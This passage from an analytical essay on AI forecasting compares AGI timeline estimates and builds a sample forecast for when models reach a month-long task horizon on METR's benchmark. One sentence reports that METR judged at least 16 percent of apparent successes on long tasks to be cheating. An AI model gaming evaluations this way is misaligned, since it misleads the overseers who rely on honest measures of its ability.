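Other well-known forecasts are much later. In a survey published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. O'Neill and colleagues report that in April, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system was 2032. Metaculus's definition includes a robot that can assemble a complicated model car.

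| Event | Forecast | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 or mid-2030 (April 2026) | Not clearly stated |
| Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 (Halstead, August 2026) | Fastest feasible progress |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 (November 2026) | No deliberate slowdown |
| AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) | No deliberate slowdown |
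| First general AI system, with robotics | Median 2032 (April 2026) | None |
| AGI, on the institute's definition | Median 2050 (spring 2026) | Arrives before 2100 |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI does arrive. Its median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80 percent, so the chance by 2050 is roughly half of that, or 40 percent. The year by which the panel would think AGI more likely than not is therefore later than 2050.

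Definitions explain much of the difference between the automated coder and AGI. A company could stop needing programmers while lawyers and accountants still did parts of their jobs better than any AI. A question's wording can also affect the forecast more than the event it describes. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job, and respondents were told to think about feasibility rather than adoption in both cases. Much of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from how people respond to "tasks" and "occupations", although Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date partly to the time needed for deployment.

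The AI Futures group gives its fourth event in the table a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028, while the figures from the institute's panel imply about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050. Definitions don't explain the difference, because the group's event is at least as demanding as the panel's AGI. Some of the difference arises because the panel answered before METR's report, and some because the group assumes that nobody slows development. The rest is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Sarma and colleagues say such disagreement persists even among people in the same organisation who look at the same data.

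Forecasts can also change a great deal while the event being forecast stays much the same. In 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 2062, and it moved 30 years earlier in about six years.

### A model forecast

A ten-year forecast should define success, give the probability of reaching it by several dates, and specify what would change those probabilities. The following example, written for December 2026, is about reliable work on long software tasks.

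The quantity being forecast is the 80 percent time horizon of the best model METR has measured, on tasks with measured or estimated human times. Cheating counts as failure, which matters because, according to Metavert, METR judged at least 16 percent of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

The threshold is one working month, or 167 hours. If METR can give only a lower bound, that bound has to reach 167 hours. The threshold counts as met on the model's release date.

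There is a 10 percent chance that a model reaches the threshold by June 2027, a 50 percent chance by December 2028 and a 90 percent chance by December 2032. There is a 5 percent chance that no model reaches it by December 2036.

The range is a judgment based on the cases below. All but the last start from Opus 4.6's 70 minutes.

| Case | Threshold reached |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 89 days, twice as fast from December 2026 | May 2027 |
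| Doubling every 89 days | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 131 days | August 2028 |
| Doubling every 196 days | December 2029 |
| Doubling every 196 days, half as fast from February 2029 | October 2030 |
| The same, starting from 27 minutes | April 2032 |

The 27-minute figure is the bottom of METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The median is four months later than the 131-day case because METR calculated its doubling times for the 50 percent horizon, and the 80 percent horizon may be growing more slowly. A reader commenting on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Opus 4.6 was close to the older trend on the 80 percent chart, although it looked like a jump on the 50 percent chart. The final 5 percent covers possibilities the cases leave out, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, a long international pause, or long tasks turning out to need abilities that current methods can't provide.

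This forecast assumes that spending on computing keeps growing quickly until about 2029 and then levels off. It also assumes that methods continue to improve, and that AI gives its developers some help without setting off a runaway acceleration. It allows for companies pausing training for months at a time, but not for years. The AI Futures forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. However, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for one, so a forecast of what will actually happen has to allow for it.

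**Observations that would bring the date forward.**

- By July 2027, METR measures an 80 percent horizon of more than 60 hours. The 89-day doubling time predicts about 64 hours by then, so the median would move to late 2027.
- Independent researchers find a similar speed-up at a second company and publish the evidence.
- AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without help. Sarma and colleagues suggest this as a trigger for revising forecasts that assume slow progress.

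**Observations that would push the date back.**

- The best 80 percent horizon is still below 7 hours in July 2027, on tasks long enough to measure it. Even the 196-day doubling time predicts slightly more than that, so the median would move to 2030 or later.
- The largest buyers of AI chips keep their spending flat for a year before 2029.
- Governments or the leading companies agree to limit training and let outsiders check that they are doing so.

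The threshold in this forecast concerns METR's tasks, so the forecast would not change with evidence that AI does much worse in real workplaces than on tests, such as the internal data Naam collected from OpenAI and Google. A forecast of when companies could hand a month of ordinary work to AI needs its own threshold, and this evidence would make its range later.
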